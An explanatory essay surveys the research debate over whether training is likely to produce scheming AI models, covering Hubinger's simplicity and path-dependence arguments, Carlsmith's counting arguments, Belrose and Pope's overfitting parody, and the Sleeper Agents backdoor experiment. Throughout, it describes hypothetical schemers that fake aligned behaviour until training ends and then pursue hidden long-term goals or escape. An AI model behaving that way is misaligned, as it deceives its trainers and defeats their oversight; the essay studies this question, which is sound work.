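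Hubinger was unsure how much the final model depends on the path training takes, and so argued the case under both high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models. For example, copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized quite differently. If path dependence is low, similar runs produce much the same model. Grokking is some evidence for low path dependence, as is Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent and random sampling mostly produce the same functions. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

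If the training path matters, a model starts with rough proxies and improves them while it learns about the world. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect its proxies before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thought this order was unlikely, because each further improvement to a proxy adds less reward, and early gains come mostly from understanding the world. A pointer also needs many corrections. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if it sees a person first.

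Deception would need only one change, extending a proxy from the present task to the long term. A model that wants gold coins forever and understands training has a reason to use everything it knows about the designers' wishes, so its reward rises at once. After that, its reward no longer depends on which proxy it has, so training stops correcting the proxy. The argument is coherent, but Hubinger gave no measurements of how long any of the three paths is or how steeply reward rises along it.

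If the path training takes does not matter, Hubinger expected simplicity and speed to be among the factors that determine which kind of model results. Counting gives a first estimate of simplicity. There is essentially one way for a model to have exactly the designers' goal, several ways for it to point to that goal, and a huge number of other long-term goals it could have. A more careful version divides each model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. All three kinds of model need the same world model and search procedure, so only their objectives differ in length. A more complicated intended goal needs a longer objective or a longer pointer, but the simplest long-term goal stays the same length.

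Hubinger did not know how large the schemers' advantage would be. An advantage of 10 bits would make them about 1,000 times as probable, and a modest change to training might reverse it. If the advantage were 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training altogether. Hubinger was less worried about models trained only to predict text, since prediction is a simple goal.

### Double descent as evidence against a preference for speed

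A preference for fast computation would disfavour schemers, because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its own goal before it behaves well. Hubinger doubted that developers could use this preference to avoid schemers. The main evidence was a double-descent curve for translation models, on which the smallest model that fits the training data exactly has the worst test loss. If model size is a proxy for computing time, a strict preference for speed would select that model. Hubinger concluded that real data suit a preference for simplicity rather than speed, so developers who want good generalization will move away from favouring speed.

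Double descent is weak evidence about speed. In Nakkiran and colleagues' image networks, choosing the best weight decay for each size largely removed the peak in test error without changing the amount of computation per input. Networks at the threshold therefore did badly because of how they fit the data, not because they did too little computation. Larger networks still did better, so a severe limit on computation would reduce accuracy, but double descent isn't needed to show that.

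Hubinger also predicted that if models became available in order of simplicity, the first one to fit the data would generalize best, and double descent should disappear. Researchers could in principle test this.

### Carlsmith's arguments and doubts

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) treats counting and simplicity as separate arguments. It is about models that have goals, understand their situation and train on varied tasks with long horizons. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes the report's two counting arguments. In the strict argument, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while schemers can have a very wide range of goals. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith does not endorse this argument and finds the hazy one more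 convincing. In the hazy argument, there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

The simplicity argument is that training can give a schemer a very simple goal, because so many different goals would motivate scheming. Carlsmith warns that "simple" has several meanings. It can mean that the network's algorithm would be short if rewritten as a program. It can also mean that the algorithm uses few of the network's own parameters. It is clearer why training would favour this second kind of simplicity, since the spared parameters can be used to increase reward in other ways. But some people use "simple" to mean only "probable before seeing the evidence", which makes it circular to argue that schemers are probable because they are simple.

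Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simple goal. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out saves a millionth of the model. This overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty in order to fake it. Once the model has the concept, its goal needs only a pointer to it. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would save at most about 50 parameters compared with a goal of average length, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

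These savings are a tiny share of the model's capacity, but they could still have a large effect on probability. If the probability of a goal halves with every extra bit, a saving of 50 bits makes it about 10^15 times as probable. Carlsmith does not assume that training follows such a rule. The rule would also apply to anything extra that a schemer needs, such as instructions for reasoning about training and for deciding when to stop pretending. If these took 60 bits, schemers would be about 1,000 times less probable overall, despite their simpler goals. The answer therefore depends on differences of a few dozen bits in a network with a trillion parameters, and nobody can measure differences that small.

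Carlsmith also argues that if training selected the simplest long-term goal, it might produce a model whose goal is to maximize hydrogen, even if all its training was about gold coins. One could reply that the goals that matter in training become simpler for the model to adopt, but this would make the intended goal simpler too. Carlsmith further doubts that the case for simple functions extends easily to goals. Even if networks favour simple functions because real patterns tend to be simple, the data contain no true goal to discover in the same way. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

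### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope reply to the counting arguments with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. So more networks overfit than generalize, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

They illustrate it with a network trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which allows about 10^430,100,828 different functions. The training set had 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of these correctly, but only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those would also get at least half of the other sums right. Yet the trained network generalized to new problems.

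The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can express more functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. But wider networks usually generalize better when their training is suitably scaled. The poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues expressed some functions that fail this way, so one cannot save the argument by supposing that networks are unable to express them.

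Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The principle works for the faces of a die because people design dice to land on each face equally often. But if we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. If we divided the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event would get a probability of one half.

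The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed a restricted version of the principle of indifference that applies only to the most fundamental causes. This could save the counting argument about schemers if a model's goal were a separate component that explained everything the model did. Belrose and Pope reject that picture. They see a goal as a summary of behaviour, and argue that a general machine that could pursue any goal would waste capacity on information its actual goal does not need. Carlsmith replied that people do seem to have represented goals that explain what they do, as when someone buys a flight to New York because they want to be there.

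Belrose and Pope counter the simplicity argument by pointing out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape. They put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously start to scheme at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

### Counting programs instead of functions

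In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions does not work, but argued for counting programs instead. For example, suppose a computer reads a tape of 25 bits, each set by a coin toss, and ignores everything after the end of the program. A program that draws a straight line through the data takes 10 bits. One that memorizes the data takes 20, and the remaining 5 bits determine its answers on new inputs.

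| What one counts | Straight line | Memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Tapes | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 2⁵ = 32 |

Functions that memorize outnumber the line by 32 to one. When we count tapes instead, those that produce the line outnumber those that memorize by 1,024 to one, because the line's program leaves 15 bits free instead of 5. The free bits do nothing, but each way of filling them is a different tape. Counting tapes therefore predicts that a learner will generalize.

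Hubinger then applied the method to schemers. Suppose that the simplest aligned objective takes 30 bits and any long-term objective takes 45, with 20 to make it long-term and 25 to specify what it is about. Each schemer is 15 bits longer than the aligned model and about 33,000 times less probable. But there are 2²⁵ schemers, one for each way of filling the last 25 bits. Their combined probability is 2⁻²⁰, against 2⁻³⁰ for the aligned model, so a schemer is 1,024 times as probable. Hubinger wrote that the absence of overfitting is "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely", since it shows that training prefers short programs to memorizing.

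The calculation is correct, but its conclusion depends on the assumed lengths. Another commenter pointed out that it allows for only one non-scheming goal. Many other goals might be close enough to the reward to earn the same score without leading to scheming. With 1,024 of these, each 30 bits long, the scheming and non-scheming groups would be equally probable. Hubinger accepted the point and defended the model as deliberately simple. The model also assumes that every way of filling the 25 bits gives a working goal, and that scheming needs no extra machinery.

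Belrose objected that deep learning does not resemble random programs on a universal computer, and that favouring short programs is a substantive assumption. Hubinger answered that the preference follows from giving each bit on the computer's tape an equal chance of being 0 or 1. Both are right. Random bits do produce the preference, but Hubinger's answer assumes that the bits of a program should be random, rather than the outputs of a function.

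### Counting weight settings

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that the relevant quantity is the number of settings of a network's weights that produce each kind of behaviour. Hubinger replied that the arguments had always been about weight settings. Turner asked how, then, the 2022 talk could have counted only one model with exactly the designers' goal, when a network's symmetries give every function a great many weight settings. Hubinger said that the talk had been informal, and that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to count them effectively. Turner agreed with that.

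Belrose went further and took the probabilities from the known distribution that the initial weights are drawn from, which removes the need to assume that unknown outcomes are equally likely. Belrose would not call the result a counting argument.

By the end, the three disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. They all rejected a count in which every function is equally likely, and treated the weights as more important than the functions. John Wentworth also thought that the essay had refuted a common but mediocre version of the argument. He believed that a better version exists, in which general search appears for the same reason that large networks generalize, because it compresses the solution, but he doubted that search has this advantage in current architectures.

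Nobody has made the comparison needed here, between the probability of weights that give a successful schemer and the probability of weights that give a successful non-schemer. Scherlis and Belrose later estimated local volume, but only for the region around a single trained network, and their estimates are still very rough for language models. Probabilities under the starting distribution would also not settle the question for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights.

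Hubinger pointed instead to *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which he and others deliberately trained models to misbehave on a cue. Safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones, and Hubinger first said that this disproved the idea that training will remove deceptive reasoning by itself. Turner objected that directly trained behaviour may be much harder to remove than deception that a model arrives at through its own goals, and Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was too strong. The experiment shows that large models can learn the sharp change of behaviour that Belrose and Pope thought networks would resist, but not that they would learn it without being deliberately trained to.

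### What to believe when the bias is unknown

Carlsmith replied that someone who knows little about the inductive bias should still take schemers seriously. If we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would be odd to feel sure that he did not eat Chinese food. Now suppose that last week Bob could choose between 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and he went golfing. Counting would have misled us about that outing, but this tells us little about where he eats.

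Carlsmith compares the success of deep learning to the golf example. We learned that training avoids overfitting, even though more functions overfit than generalise. To conclude that training also avoids schemers, Carlsmith argues, we would need to know what property it favours and that schemers lack that property. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers may have it. Another is consistent behaviour on old and new data, but a schemer also pursues the same goal on both. If Belrose and Pope have direct evidence that training's inductive bias makes schemers less likely, Carlsmith would rather discuss that than the philosophy behind the principle of indifference.

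The restaurant example is persuasive partly because restaurants are natural things to count. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that some ways of dividing up the possibilities would give a different answer. It is much less clear what to count for AI systems. Ten thousand long-term goals might be ten thousand separate chances of getting a schemer, or they might all describe one unlikely kind of network.

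Carlsmith also noted that the essay does not address arguments about the path of training. For instance, Hubinger's story about extending a proxy to the long term does not depend on how many goals there are.

### "You don't get what you train for"

The dispute resumed in a later review of the essay, after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) brought a similar argument to a wider public. The book's website says that an AI might pursue something other than what it was trained for because "there are many ways to perform well in training". A reviewer objected that this fits badly with CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected the agent's goal. A vast number of strange rules would also have matched those levels, yet the agent learned the one the researchers wanted.

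Another commenter answered that even after weighting the rules by any reasonable estimate of a network's inductive bias, most of the probable ones lead to something other than what people want. The reviewer asked why this argument does not also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages that were not in their instruction training.

Steven Byrnes persuaded the reviewer to lower an initially high rating of the essay. In his view, counting and simplicity are the same argument. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever bits come next will complete it. More importantly, every goal fits the training data if the schemer is capable enough, because the best way to pursue any goal is to give the right answers until training ends.

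This is why CoinRun cannot settle the matter. Moving the coin exposes an agent that heads for the wall, but a schemer that wanted to reach the wall and knew it was in training would fetch the coin anyway. Byrnes added that such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents and may not be a good way to think about current language models either. He agreed that counting goals provides almost no evidence of danger if scheming is not a real possibility for other reasons.

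Belrose and Pope could still argue that only an unusual kind of network can deceive. Byrnes accepts that, by counting, a random network is unlikely to have this ability, but assumes that developers have built a very capable system, which already has it. That is reasonable for the ability to deceive, but to use it on its own trainers, a system also needs a suitable long-term goal, which capability alone does not guarantee.

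### Bertrand's paradox

In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong returned to the question of what to count, using a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a randomly chosen chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

| How one picks the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
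| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats some quantity as equally likely to take any value, and none is more correct than the others. The post compared this with counting an AI system's possible goals. Such counting flattens a complicated object onto a simpler space, which can distort proportions as badly as a map that makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

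One critic replied that training does draw from a definite distribution, even if we are unsure what it is, and that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any distribution not built to favour them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and offered a comparison from biology. Very few of the possible genomes for creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet it is not hard to find a selection process that reliably does. We do not know how hard it is to find one that reliably produces AI systems that leave people alive.

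The critic also thought that refusing to name a probability does not avoid assigning one. Almost anyone would accept a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and costs a cent if it does not, and accepting it implies some probability. The author agreed, and also accepted that counting arguments are some evidence, though the less they reflect how training works, the weaker that evidence is.

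Bertrand's puzzle has no single answer because its statement leaves out how the chord is picked. The question about training is different, since developers choose the starting distribution, the data and the optimizer. Together these determine how likely training is to produce a schemer, but nobody can calculate that probability.

### What good generalization rules out

The overfitting parody refutes the simplest form of the strict argument. If training drew evenly from all the functions that fit the data, networks would fail on nearly every new input, and they don't. So the fact that many goals or functions fit the data is not enough to predict what training will produce.

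A competent schemer would also pass in-distribution tests, so a good score does not show whether the inductive bias favours schemers or models with the intended goal. Belrose and Pope also rely on Miller and colleagues' finding that accuracy carries over to changed data. But that finding had exceptions, and the study did not include models with a reason to hide their later behaviour.

Hubinger's opposite inference has the same weakness. Good generalization suggests that training tends to produce solutions that are compact by some measure, but it cannot show that scheming is one of them. The estimate of 0.1 per cent and the claim that schemers are the default both need evidence about which model training produces when several would behave alike. More held-out tests of the usual kind would not provide that evidence.
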